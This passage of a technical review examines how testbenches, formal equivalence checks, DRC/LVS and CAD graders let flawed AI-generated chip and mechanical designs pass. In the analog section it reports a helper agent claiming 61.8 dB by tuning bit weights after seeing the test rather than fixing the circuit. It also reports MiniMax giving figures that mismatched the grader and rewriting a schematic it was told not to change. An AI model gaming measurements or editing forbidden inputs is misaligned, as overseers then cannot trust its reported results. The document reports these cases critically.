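*NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what weak testbenches let through. Its benchmark uses designs from Tiny Tapeout, an educational programme that puts many people's small circuits on one manufactured chip. In each task, a model must replace a module that has been removed from a project. The model is given the rest of the project's code but no description of the missing module, so it has to infer what the module should do.

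Ghorab and colleagues first tried the testbenches written by the projects' designers. Code that compiled passed them 95% to 97% of the time. The median testbench reached about 67% coverage and contained one assertion, a statement that checks a result. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage.

They then switched to formal equivalence checking with the open-source tool Yosys. Yosys joins the original module and the model's version into a larger circuit called a miter, which feeds the same inputs to both and compares their outputs. A single signal stays high while all the outputs agree, and a solver searches for any input that would make it low.

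For modules with memory, the tool also has to reason about time. It checks that the two versions agree after reset, and then that agreement in one cycle leads to agreement in the next. The results were much lower than the testbench scores:

| Model | Code that compiles | Proven equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (480 billion parameters) | 86.8% | 23.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77.7% | 20.7% |
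| Kimi-K2-0905 | 76.6% | 19.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 62.4% | 14.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.7% | 3.5% |

If Qwen3-Coder's compiled code passed the testbenches at the typical rate, about 83% of its attempts would pass, but only 23.4% would have a proof. Roughly 72% of the passes would therefore be unproven. If all the unproven modules were broken, the testbenches' catch rate would be at most 7%.

Some of the unproven modules may still work, because the tool can fail to find a proof even when two designs are equivalent. When Ghorab and colleagues compared each original module with itself, their general script succeeded on 1,114 of 3,062 tasks. They dropped the other 64%, which would have needed manual adjustment. Even for the remaining tasks, a proof is harder to find for a model's version than for an identical copy, because the model's version usually has a different structure. Equivalence may also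 be too strict a test when a task has no specification, since a model might write a module that would work in the chip but differs from the original on inputs that the rest of the chip never sends.

The true share of false passes is therefore below 72%, though probably still large. A testbench that accepts 95% of everything that compiles provides little evidence about whether a design is correct. Tiny Tapeout's testbenches are also far weaker than those of a commercial chip project, so these results don't show how large the gap is in industry.

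### Older benchmarks and harder ones

VerilogEval and RTLLM, another widely used benchmark, both rely on simulation. The cleanest way to measure their false passes would be to use proof to check the designs they accept. Neither *NotSoTiny* nor *ChipBench* does this, since both use new tasks. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) measures how many designs for VerilogEval and RTLLM tasks pass a testbench but are still wrong. However, a language model wrote those testbenches, so the result doesn't measure how often the benchmarks' own tests pass wrong designs.

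Collini and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing models on VerilogEval and VeriThoughts, a benchmark that uses equivalence checking. VeriReason, which was trained using testbench results, was competitive with general models of similar size on VerilogEval but had only a marginal advantage on VeriThoughts. Models trained on formally verified examples were among the best open models on VeriThoughts. The benchmarks differ in both their tasks and their checks, so either difference could explain the pattern.

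The high scores on VerilogEval also come partly from easy tasks, as its designs average only 16 lines of code. Yu and colleagues collected 44 modules that average 62 lines, including parts of real processors, and tested them with hand-picked cases and more than 1,000 random inputs. MAGE, a system of cooperating AI agents, scores about 95% on VerilogEval but 37% on these modules, and Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.74% on them.

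CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) is another demanding benchmark. It has one set of tasks for models that answer in a single attempt and another for agents that can work through files. Yubeaton and colleagues published these scores in March 2026:

| Model | Single-attempt tasks | Agent tasks, no tools | Agent tasks, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 58.61% | 47.39% | 42.39% |
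| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.66% | 36.74% | 43.48% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 49.67% | 41.96% | 45.65% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.35% | 34.05% | 21.74% |
| MiniMax | 33.11% | 23.91% | 23.55% |

Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a lower bound on what AI can do now. Some models did worse with tools because they had to find the files themselves and submit their answer by editing one of them, and some runs crashed. Stricter instructions brought Gemini back up to 47.61%.

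CVDP's testbenches reject many more designs than Tiny Tapeout's do. When Ghorab and colleagues ran three models on CVDP, more than half of the code that compiled then failed the testbenches. CVDP's harder tasks explain some of the difference, but passing a testbench that rejects half of the designs it tests is stronger evidence that a design is correct than passing one that rejects 5%.

### How deep a proof goes

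Some proofs about blocks with memory use bounded model checking, which covers only a set number of clock cycles. The solver searches for a disagreement within the first k cycles and doesn't check any after that. A method called k-induction can remove this limit by proving that a property that has held for k cycles must also hold in the next one, but it is harder for the solver and doesn't always succeed. Ghorab and colleagues set their depth to 30 cycles and warn that faults that need a longer start-up sequence may go undetected.

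Hossain and colleagues recorded the depth of each proof for 629 repairs selected by their system. All of them compiled, and 430 passed both a testbench and a check that the repair hadn't broken behaviour that was already correct. Of those 430, 140 had an unbounded proof of equivalence, and 109 of these also met limits on chip area, delay and power. A team that relied on testbenches alone would report 3.9 times as many repairs as one that required every check.

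The three-quarters of repairs that dropped out weren't necessarily bad. None of the 321 that dropped out between the testbench and the final step had failed a test of function, although 81 of them exceeded the limits on area, delay or power. For 290 of the 321, the proof was bounded at 20 cycles or fewer, because the system gives the unbounded verdict only to circuits without memory. The other 31 had no valid reference for area, delay and power. The 199 repairs that dropped out before the testbench step came from a set of security faults, where the system had scanned for the weakness but had no adequate test of function.

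Some faults appear only after more cycles than the bounds cover. Hossain and colleagues set k to twice the width of the widest counter or state register plus the number of pipeline stages, up to a maximum of 64. For an 8-bit counter with one stage, that gives 17 cycles, so the proof would not cover a fault that appears only when the counter wraps around at cycle 256. They describe the formula as a way to limit computation and don't claim that it is complete.

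### Errors in the reference and the specification

Like LVS, equivalence checking passes a faithful copy of a wrong reference. It also rejects a correct design that differs from that reference.

*Verify the Verifier* (2026) found such errors in existing hardware code. Its system uses a language model to write assertions from a block's documentation, then checks them formally against the reference RTL. Of the 167 assertions that reached this step, 71 qualified and 86 were false positives, meaning they failed on the reference itself. The model didn't make up most of these. In three of the blocks, they correctly stated a documented requirement that the reference didn't meet.

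One of the three, CSRNG, generates random numbers for cryptography. According to its documentation, it acknowledges a request after all the requested data has been consumed, but the RTL sends the acknowledgement as soon as the data exists, before software has read it. If a model wrote this block from the documentation, equivalence checking would reject the model's version. An engineer would then have to decide whether the documentation or the original RTL was wrong, because the proof can't show which.

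Somebody has to write the reference for a new design, and AI can't yet do this reliably. Engineers often write a simplified version of a block in a language such as Python and compare the RTL with it. Yu and colleagues also asked models to write these reference versions, and in early 2026 Claude 4.5 Opus got fewer than 16% of the Python ones right.

Specifications can also contradict themselves. Tran (2026), in *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification*, had GPT-4o write properties for an arbiter, a block that decides which of several requesters goes next. The description specified that requesters take turns, which requires remembering which one went last, but the module's declaration allowed no memory. GPT-4o wrote properties that followed the description, so no circuit of the declared kind could satisfy them.

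### Assertions that hold because nothing happens

Formal tools can check assertions without a reference design, but an assertion can be true for an uninteresting reason. Suppose that a block must switch on an alarm whenever a calculation overflows:

```verilog
assign overflow = 1'b0;
assert property (@(posedge clk) overflow |-> alarm);
```

The first line contains a fault that holds the overflow signal at zero. The second asserts that the alarm is high in every clock cycle when overflow is high. Overflow is never high, so the tool proves the assertion even if nothing drives the alarm, a result engineers call a vacuous pass.

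The usual defence is a cover property, with which the tool searches for at least one sequence of events in which the trigger occurs. Here the tool would find none, so the engineer would know to look at the first line. Tran's system required a proof of every assertion and a reachable example for every cover property before it accepted a repair.

This defence can raise false alarms. On an 8-bit counter, Tran's system proved all the assertions, but the cover property required the counter to reach its highest value, which takes at least 256 cycles. The tool didn't search that far by default, so it reported a vacuous result, and all five runs failed even though the repair was correct.

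Tran also found a false pass caused by the tool. Engineers often keep assertions in a separate module and attach them to the design with a command called bind. The built-in SystemVerilog reader in Yosys 0.61 discarded that module and gave only a general notice about removing something unused. The solver then had nothing to prove, so it reported a pass on RTL with a known bug. When Tran put the same assertions directly into the buggy code, the check failed as it should.

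Tran's experiment covered only six modules with one inserted bug each, and GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so it can't show how common these problems are. It does suggest an easy precaution, which is to run every new check on a design with a known fault and see whether the check fails. Doing this with many small inserted faults is called mutation testing. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) ranks mutation testing above syntax checks, formal agreement with the RTL and coverage as evidence that a set of assertions is good. It ranks agreement with the specification highest. An assertion that agrees with the RTL may just describe a bug in the RTL.

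### How often human-designed chips work first time

Human engineers also send faulty logic to the factory. Siemens EDA, which sells chip design software, and Wilson Research Group survey verification engineers every two years. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that the first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

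The rate of first-time silicon success was historically around 30% and had dropped to 24% by the 2022 survey, according to Harry Foster, who leads the study at Siemens and is quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. Part of the fall since then may come from a change in method. Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022 and moved to a commercial provider of survey participants in 2024, so results from before and after the change aren't directly comparable. The 2024 and 2026 editions used the same method, so the drop from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable. The 2026 figure still depends on a small sample, since only 320 of the 604 participants in Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* worked on custom chips, and the sample had an especially large share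 of processor and AI accelerator projects.

SemiWiki reports that logic or functional flaws caused about half of these failures in 2022. Since 76% of projects needed at least one more manufacturing run, that would be roughly 38% of all projects. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that logic and functional errors were still the leading type of flaw in 2024. In the 2026 announcement, Foster describes them as a major contributor, alongside firmware, power, timing, safety and security, but gives no percentage.

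Checking blocks one at a time cannot catch some of the remaining failures. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that even when a block is correct, with full coverage and proven properties, the product can fail when its parts interact under real conditions. The survey is also no longer a purely human baseline, because 82.8% of participants in Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* report using AI in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% use it broadly across the whole process.

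The 5% is a share of whole chips, so it can't be compared with NotSoTiny's 23.4%, which is a share of modules that average 118 lines. If a chip has 1,000 blocks with independent faults, and every failure comes from a faulty block, then each block must be right about 99.7% of the time for 5% of chips to work first time. Human teams reach that kind of reliability after spending about half their project time on verification, whereas the models in NotSoTiny had one attempt and no chance to test it.

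## What can still be wrong in a chip layout that passes its checks?

DRC and LVS check a layout's geometry and connections, but not its electrical side effects. Every wire has some resistance, and two wires that run close together act as a small capacitor. Digital circuits tolerate much of this resistance and capacitance because they only have to tell ones from zeros. In an analog circuit, the exact voltage carries the information, so a shift of a few millivolts can spoil the result.

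In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, Yoshioka (2026) had AI agents design an analog-to-digital converter and recorded what went wrong after the layout had passed DRC and LVS. This type of circuit measures a voltage and outputs a number. The agents designed it for SKY130, a manufacturing process with public rules and device models.

### The converter and the experiment

The converter measures its input in 11 comparisons, each of which gives one bit. It first compares the input with half of the full range and keeps or removes that amount depending on the result. It then tries a quarter and continues halving the amount until it has all 11 bits. An array of capacitors supplies these amounts, with twice as much capacitance for each bit as for the next smaller one, and a circuit called a comparator makes each comparison. The agents' converter had to deliver 5.12 million results a second.

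Yoshioka required an accuracy of at least 60 decibels (dB) in simulation after parasitic extraction. At 60 dB, the signal has a million times the combined power of the errors. A perfect converter would need about 9.7 bits to reach 60 dB, and a perfect 11-bit converter would reach 68 dB. The design also had to meet limits on power and area.

Three design agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, worked in separate sandboxes. The first received a reference design from an older converter for a different process. Yoshioka had removed the layout files and process-specific numbers but left the circuit, relative device sizes, design notes and pictures of the floor plan. The second agent received only the specification. The third received the specification and instructions to build and test simplified models of every block before designing the circuits. Each agent wrote programs to generate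 the layout, then ran the tools, read the results and revised the programs.

A separate supervising agent ran the experiment and gave no design advice. It recalculated the accuracy from the raw simulated waveforms, reran DRC and LVS, and searched the logs for signs that an agent had read another's files. When a design agent got stuck, the supervisor could call in a helper agent with a stronger model. The supervisor also sent every design agent the same instructions at fixed points, including one to list anything that DRC and LVS would pass but that could still make the chip fail.

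### The loss after parasitic extraction

Agents in all three conditions produced layouts that passed the design rule check (DRC) and the layout-versus-schematic check (LVS), but every converter fell below 60 dB in the first simulation that included the layout's parasitics.

| | Reference design | Specification only | Specification and procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the schematic | 65.99 dB | 61.21 dB | 66.79 dB |
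| First result after extraction | 57.67 dB | 52.19 dB | 53.87 dB |
| Final result after extraction | 63.71 dB | 59.90 dB | 61.95 dB |
| Area in square micrometres | 35,723 | 99,745 | 55,498 |
| Time to signoff | 18.9 hours | Not reached | 26.8 hours |
| Extra help | None | Human advice and helper agent | Helper agent |

The losses of 8 to 13 dB equal 1.4 to 2.1 bits of accuracy. Finding and repairing the causes took longer than any other stage. The specification-only agent's final converter fell 0.1 dB short of the target with typical transistors and missed by more at the extremes of manufacturing variation. It reached 55.42 dB with fast transistors, and with slow ones a conversion took 134.5 nanoseconds when only 97.7 were available.

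### Uneven wiring in the capacitor array

The agent with the reference design lost its 8 dB in the capacitor array. Designers build such an array from identical small units, so that a bit with twice the capacitance has twice as many units. The agent had spread each bit's units symmetrically around the centre of the array. This standard arrangement, called common-centroid, cancels gradual variations across the chip. The agent then traced the loss in five steps:

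1. It deleted one kind of parasitic at a time from the extracted circuit and simulated again. Deleting the resistance changed nothing. Deleting the capacitance between the bits' wires and the top plate of the array restored the accuracy.
2. It added up that capacitance for each bit. The largest bit, whose units sat close together, had 0.36 femtofarads (fF, a millionth of a billionth of a farad) per unit. The smaller bits had scattered units and longer wires, and their figures ran from 0.44 to 0.67 fF.
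3. It put these values into a small Python model of the converter, which reproduced the 57.7 dB.
4. It gathered the smaller bits in rings around the centre and moved the largest bit to the outside. The figures now lay between 0.358 and 0.384 fF for every bit.
5. The Python model predicted 63.9 dB for the new arrangement, and the full simulation gave 63.6 dB.

The output was wrong because the units gained unequal amounts of unwanted capacitance. If every unit had gained 0.36 fF, the ratios between the bits would have stayed the same. Instead, the largest bit had the wrong value relative to the others, and the output was off by about three steps at the point where that bit switches on and all the smaller ones switch off. LVS couldn't detect this because it compares the devices in the netlist, and the unwanted capacitance isn't one of them.

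Yoshioka gives the agent slightly too much credit in writing that it worked out by itself that the units need equal wiring as well as a symmetrical arrangement. The design advice that all three agents received before starting their layouts already asked them to equalise the wiring conditions of all units. The agent did discover by itself that its layout didn't do so, and it measured the effect and repaired the layout.

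### Half a femtofarad at the comparator

The specification-only agent started from 52.2 dB, and its first repairs worsened this to 47.8 dB. It then tested one explanation at a time in short simulations. It ruled out slow settling in the capacitor array, a timing race after the comparator, wrong bit values and too little time to sample the input, which left the comparator itself as the remaining explanation.

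A comparator of this kind has two output nodes, and the one that switches first indicates which input is higher. In the agent's layout, one node had about 0.5 fF more parasitic capacitance than the other, which slowed it down. The comparator therefore changed its decision when the inputs differed by a small voltage, called the offset, instead of when they were equal. A constant offset does little harm because it shifts every reading by the same amount, but this one changed during each conversion. As the converter worked through its bits, the average voltage at the comparator's inputs rose from 0.9 to 1.79 volts and the offset went from +2 to −34 millivolts. One output step is less than 2 millivolts, even if the full range is twice the 1.8-volt supply, so the comparator was deciding different bits against thresholds that differed by many steps.

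The agent rebuilt the comparator symmetrically, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A grounded shield on the output wires and a change to the circuit that detects the decision then held the offset at +0.24 millivolts over the whole range, and accuracy rose to 61.0 dB. The stronger helper agent did part of this analysis.

Unwanted wiring capacitance had also slowed the converter, so the helper shrank the unit capacitors to gain speed. This changed the wiring's share of each bit's capacitance, which shifted the bit values again, and the accuracy that had recovered dropped. The final 59.90 dB comes from that version.

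### Results that only looked like passes

The agent with the reference design at one point reported 66.99 dB after extraction, well above the target. The extraction software, Magic, had made this figure too high. In the mode that also extracts resistance, it converted the capacitance between two signal wires into capacitance to ground. Capacitance to ground can slow a signal, but it doesn't let one signal disturb another, so the simulation no longer showed the fault in the capacitor array. A netlist that combined resistance and capacitance from separate extractions gave 57.67 dB. The mistake was found through the supervising agent's own verification and the standard instruction to explain the gap between schematic and layout by changing one thing at a time. The false figure was also 1 dB better than the schematic's, which should have raised suspicion, since parasitics rarely improve a circuit.

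In another case, a logic block passed LVS although it lacked some of its connections. Yoshioka doesn't explain how that happened. LVS would accept such a block if the reference netlist lacked the same connections, or if the software treated separate pieces of wire as joined because they had the same label. An agent also exported a layout file without its ports, the markers other tools use to find where to connect the block. Yoshioka credits independent recalculation, repeated checks and the standard checkpoints collectively with finding these faults.

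The last false pass came just before the deadline, when the helper agent in the specification-only condition reported 61.8 dB without having repaired the circuit. Each bit of a converter's output normally counts for exactly twice the next. The helper replaced these values with others it had calculated from the extracted capacitances and chosen after seeing the test result, so it had optimised the measurement instead of the design. A real chip would need a calibration procedure to find such values, and this design had none. The supervising agent rejected the new values and scored the converter with ordinary binary ones, like the other two.

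A smaller experiment in the same paper tested two openly available models on six design tasks for a commercial 65-nanometre process. Kimi K3 passed five and MiniMax M3 passed two. The grader measured every submission itself, and for one amplifier MiniMax's reported figures didn't match the grader's. In a layout task, MiniMax rewrote a schematic it had been told not to change. That kind of edit could let a wrong layout pass LVS, because LVS compares the layout with the schematic.

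LVS also has settings that change what counts as a match. In *Multi-Agent AI Design of a Nanowatt Biomedical Low-Pass Filter* (2026), the default LVS setting compared only a transistor's type and polarity, so it accepted a transistor that somebody had deliberately swapped for a high-voltage version. A stricter setting rejected it. In the same paper, a layout program generated 66 layouts of a filter by setting each of 33 parameters to its lower and upper limits. All 66 passed DRC, but LVS then found short circuits in two.

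### How general the analog results are

Yoshioka, the study's only author, also supplied the reference design and the human advice. The study reports one main circuit and one design per condition, so chance may explain some of the differences between the three agents. Nobody has manufactured the converter, and the simulations leave out electrical noise and the random mismatch between devices made from identical drawings. Mismatch matters here because it would disturb the same capacitor ratios that the wiring did.

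*AnalogLayoutWorld* (Peiji Li, Jianqiu Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence with a benchmark of 40 analog circuits for the same SKY130 process. The agent receives a finished netlist and has three hours to produce a layout. The grader runs DRC and LVS, extracts the parasitics and repeats the electrical tests that the netlist had passed before layout. Full acceptance also requires a reasonably compact shape. Across 13 combinations of model and agent software, 91.1% of attempts produced a layout file and 21.3% met every criterion. The table shows four of those combinations and Novara, a specialised system from the team that made the benchmark.

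| System | DRC | LVS | Simulation after extraction | All criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novara | 97.5% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 72.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.2% | 98.3% | 82.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.5% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 62.5% |
| GLM-5.3 (OpenCode) | 80.0% | 69.2% | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.0% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

The best models' layouts nearly always pass DRC and LVS, and these checks no longer distinguish good layouts from bad ones. At least 15% of the GPT-6 Astra layouts that passed both checks failed the simulation, as did at least 23% of Novara's. The true share of faulty layouts may be higher, because a layout can pass the simulation and still have other faults.

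The loss can be much larger than in Yoshioka's converters. *PANDA* (2026), a system that designs analog circuits from a written request, produced an amplifier whose bandwidth fell from 10.84 to 4.19 megahertz once the simulation included the layout's parasitics. Its gain stayed high, so it would have passed a test of gain alone.

### Digital layout

Digital layout is easier to check because the tools arrange ready-made cells whose timing the foundry has characterised, and static timing analysis can account for the extracted wire delays. Much of the remaining work is removing DRC violations that the automatic tools leave. On five designs, the built-in repair of Innovus, a widely used commercial layout tool, reduced the violations from 34 to 22 in the smallest case and from 9,395 to 2,750 in the largest.

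Those counts come from *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), which introduces PostEDA-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of repair. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who surveyed AI design systems.) Of its 145 tasks, 70 ask an agent to remove DRC violations. Some of the violations are artificial, either drawn by hand or inserted into a clean layout, and the rest are real ones that remained after a full design run. An agent can inspect the layout, move or change shapes and rerun DRC, with a limit of eight actions. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with no violations.

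| Model | Artificial violations | Real violations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.00% | 54.67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.50% | 36.66% |
| GPT-5 | 84.50% | 31.33% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82.00% | 27.99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.00% | 16.66% |

Real violations are harder to fix mainly because many need several coordinated edits. GPT-5 fixed 63% of those that needed one edit and 6% of those that needed more. The tight action limit also caused some of the failures, since doubling it raised Gemma's success on real violations by about 15 points.

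An agent could also clear a violation by deleting a connection, and DRC would then pass a broken circuit. Liu, Xu and colleagues later checked for this by extracting the netlists of 648 successful repairs by three of the models, and found no changed connections or missing devices. All the edits that broke circuits were in attempts that DRC had already rejected. The audit left out Claude Opus 5, the best performer, and didn't measure whether the edits had changed the timing.

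AI agents taking a chip from RTL to layout fail more often at using the tools than at passing the checks. In *Can AI Agents Really Complete RTL-to-GDS?*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of agent, running four models, on a small open-source processor called PicoRV32, with commercial tools and two timing targets. Written guidance about the tools helped the agents understand individual steps but not complete the whole flow reliably. Among agents that made similar progress, design quality relative to runtime and cost differed by a factor of up to 141. Mismatches with the tools' command interfaces were a major source of failure, especially commands that work in one version or mode but not in another.

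Qiufeng Li, Rongqian Chen and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in *PDAGENT-BENCH*. In about 92% of failed scripts, the model picked the right command but gave it wrong or missing arguments. Their agent failed in the first stages of the flow unless it had a library of procedures from experienced engineers. With the library, it took three designs to layouts with no DRC violations and no late signals, including an encryption block that initially had 303 violations after routing. Script failures like these are easy to notice because the script stops with an error and doesn't deliver a layout. Errors in the finished layouts could be missed, because the benchmark leaves out LVS and so doesn't show that they contain the right circuits.

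An agent can now take a design through a wider set of checks. In *ChipOmni* (2026), an agent designed a processor and produced a layout in which two DRC programs found no violations and LVS found no errors. The evaluation also included a power grid analysis, which covers a type of fault that DRC and LVS do not.

### Physical faults that need other analyses

The faults in this group depend on how much current flows, when signals switch, how hot the chip gets and how long it has to last. A layout file contains none of that information, so someone has to supply it.

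| Fault | What goes wrong | What the analysis needs besides the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage drop | Resistance in the supply wires leaves distant gates with too little voltage | The current that each part of the chip draws |
| Crosstalk | A changing signal disturbs or delays a neighbouring one | The times at which the wires switch |
| Electromigration | Current gradually moves metal atoms until a connection fails | Currents, temperature and the limits for each layer |
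| Transistor ageing | Transistors become slower over years of use | Ageing models and the expected conditions of use |
| Random mismatch | Devices with identical drawings behave differently | Statistical data from the foundry |

By Ohm's law, a supply wire with a resistance of 2 ohms that carries 30 milliamps loses 60 millivolts, about 3% of a 1.8-volt supply. The wire may still be much wider than the DRC minimum and connect the right points. Power-grid analysis will also pass the wire if the engineer's estimate of the current is too low.

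Coupling between wires can harm a circuit even when no signal is late. *Who Plans, Who Edits?* (Dai and Mohammadi, 2026) describes an amplifier in which two wires ran side by side for about 77 micrometres. The layout matched its schematic in LVS, but the wires had 4.7 fF of parasitic capacitance between them. This lowered one feedback loop's phase margin, which measures how far the loop is from oscillating, to 11.6 degrees. The specification required 30. An AI agent moved both wires to quieter positions and enlarged some contacts, which raised the margin to at least 42.6 degrees in all nine simulated conditions. The agent had help from a program that removed parasitics one group at a time and reported how much each group contributed.

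*AnalogLayoutWorld* gives an example of electromigration in a voltage regulator that must deliver 30 milliamps. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced a layout that passed DRC, LVS and every simulation. Its output current had to pass through ten vias, the small vertical connections between two metal layers. SkyWater's limit at 90 degrees Celsius is 0.48 milliamps per via, so the ten could safely carry 4.8 milliamps, and the design needed at least 63 of them. GPT-6 Astra's layout for the same regulator had 462. DeepSeek's layout would probably work when new and then wear out early. *AnalogLayoutWorld*'s quality score includes a via count that detects this difference, but neither the score nor the acceptance test fully checks electromigration or lifetime.

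Transistors slow as they age, which can also use up a timing margin. One of the processors in PDAgent-Bench finished with a slack of 0.021 nanoseconds on a 5-nanosecond clock. If the timing analysis made no allowance for ageing, signals on the tightest path would arrive late once the path's delay had increased by about 0.4%.

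## Do checkers in mechanical and structural engineering do better?

Mechanical engineers design parts as 3D models in computer-aided design (CAD) software, and language models can write these as short programs. The field has no standard pair of checks like DRC and LVS that every design goes through before manufacture. Engineers instead combine several checks, most of which need information that the CAD file doesn't contain.

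| Question | How software answers it | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model a closed, valid solid? | It looks for gaps, surfaces that cross and stray pieces | Nothing |
| Do the parts collide? | It calculates whether solids overlap | The positions the parts move through |
| Do the dimensions fit? | It measures lengths, holes and volume | Specified values and tolerances |
| Can a workshop make it? | It compares walls and holes with limits | The limits of the manufacturing process |
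| Does it bear its load? | Finite element analysis | Material, supports and loads |
| Does it move as it should? | Simulation of the moving parts | The driving force and the expected motion |

Finite element analysis divides a part into many small pieces and calculates how they deform together under a load, which gives an estimate of the stress at every point.

### Valid solids and correct parts

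A validity check works on any model, whatever the part is for. *Zero-to-CAD* (2026), which generates CAD programs as training data, rejects a shape if its surface crosses itself or if it consists of several disconnected bodies. It also exports each shape to two common file formats, because a failed export often reveals a fault that the earlier checks missed.

Many valid solids still fail to meet the part's requirements. In *CADEngBench*, Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026) asked eight models to write programs for 300 parts. Of the 2,400 programs, 1,030 produced a valid solid, and 598 of those (58.1%) broke at least one requirement on dimensions, features or manufacturability. The benchmark had only three general manufacturability rules: walls at least 1 mm thick, holes at least 2 mm across, and holes no deeper than eight times their diameter. Singh and colleagues describe these rules as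 screens, not proof that a workshop could make the part.

They also ran finite element analyses of the generated parts and the reference parts with the same material, supports and loads. Across the eight AI models, 593 of 1,726 comparisons (34%) passed. A mismatch doesn't prove that a part would break, since a part can also differ from its reference by being stronger. But in one example, a program tied two dimensions of a part to the wrong parameter. At that parameter's smallest setting, the stress was 3.43 megapascals instead of 1.15, although the analysis ran normally. The AI models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were not the newest when the study appeared in August 2026.

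Exact measurement catches wrong dimensions if someone specifies what to measure. In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) wrote 122 checks for 13 simple parts, such as flanges, washers and brackets, and had four models design each part three times. They counted a part as a silent failure if it was a valid solid and marked as finished by the model, but failed at least one check. When the models answered in a single attempt, 22 of 156 parts (14.1%) were silent failures. Most of the errors were large, since only 2 of the 22 parts would have passed if every tolerance had been doubled.

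The rate fell to 3.2% when the software showed the models the measurements of their final part before accepting a claim that the part was done. It gave no target values or verdict, so the models had to compare the measurements with the specification themselves.

Partway through the study, Rodrigues and colleagues tightened their checks to close gaps and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen passes became failures, and no failure became a pass. The tightened checks found 48 silent failures in this set, of which the original checks had caught only 31 (65%). The original checks missed an 8 mm thick plate whose holes stopped at 5 mm, for example, because they didn't measure hole depth.

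One of the paper's authors, a practising mechanical engineer, then judged 81 of the parts without seeing the verdicts and disagreed with the tightened checks on 14. Ten of these concerned one L-shaped bracket, whose description didn't specify whether its base was 40 or 48 mm deep. Among the other parts, the engineer accepted four that the checks had failed and rejected none that they had passed. So a carefully revised checker can come close to having no false passes on simple parts with every dimension specified.

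More complicated shapes are harder to describe in measurements, so *CADSmith* (Barkley, Loghmani and Barati Farimani, 2026) adds an AI judge. Claude Sonnet writes the program, and Claude Opus, a stronger model, judges the part from its measurements and three rendered views. If Opus rejects the part, it sends back comments for revision, up to five times.

Barkley and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks with hand-written reference parts. The average mismatch between generated and reference surfaces was 28.37 for a single attempt by Sonnet, 18.19 for the system without images and 0.74 for the full system. The median fell only from 0.55 to 0.48, so a few badly wrong parts account for most of the difference in averages.

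A faulty frame for a four-rotor drone passed every check despite small gaps between its arms and hub. Its measurements looked right, its overlap with the reference was 0.985 out of 1, and the judge approved the first version. If the gaps separate the arms from the hub completely, the frame would have failed the rule in *Zero-to-CAD* that a part must be one connected body.

### Gearboxes that build but don't turn

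*CAD-bench* (2026), an anonymous submission to NeurIPS, tests some designs by setting them in motion. It has 17 tasks: three simple solids such as a cube, four parts with a few features, six denser parts such as a flange or a small screw, and four functional assemblies. A model either writes the CAD program in one attempt or works as an agent that can run software and revise the design before submitting it.

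The grader checks dimensions and position, and for some tasks it also compares the part's volume with that of a reference. Separate tests check the profile and pitch of threads. For the three gearbox tasks, the grader uses Blender, an open-source 3D program, to simulate the parts as rigid bodies, which can turn and collide but not bend. A gearbox that can't transmit the required motion scores zero.

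*CAD-bench* tests this grader with deliberately faulty designs. A solid bar between the two axle holes builds without errors and has roughly the right outline, but it scores zero because it can't transmit motion. Correct gears shifted off their axles also score zero, while the reference pair scores 0.962 out of 1. Static parts can earn partial credit. A flange without its four bolt holes scores 0.176, and one whose bolt circle is 1 mm too small scores 0.800, although it might not fit the part it bolts to.

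The table shows the results for the functional tasks, from 32 complete runs by agents and 19 by models that had one attempt.

| Task | Agents: built | Agents: average score | One attempt: built | One attempt: average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | 84.4% | 31.6% | 63.2% | 6.7% |
| Gearbox with several stages | 71.9% | 13.8% | 63.2% | 6.9% |
| Matching bolt and nut | 93.8% | 7.1% | 21.1% | 1.2% |
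| Right-angle gearbox | 96.9% | 4.0% | 15.8% | 0.0% |

Agents built the right-angle gearbox in 31 of 32 runs (96.9%), as often as they built the cube and about six times as often as models given one attempt. Yet almost none of the extra gearboxes worked, and the agents averaged 4.0% on the functional score. On the static tasks, they averaged 90.6% for the simplest parts and 76.1% for the densest. The best overall score, which gives the functional tasks the most weight, was 67.7% for an agent and 59.9% for a model with one attempt.

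All the agent runs took place in April 2026 with GPT-5.4 or its smaller version, and most configurations ran only once. The grader may also be too strict with unusual designs, because its main controls include no working gearboxes other than the reference designs.

### Testing the whole mechanism

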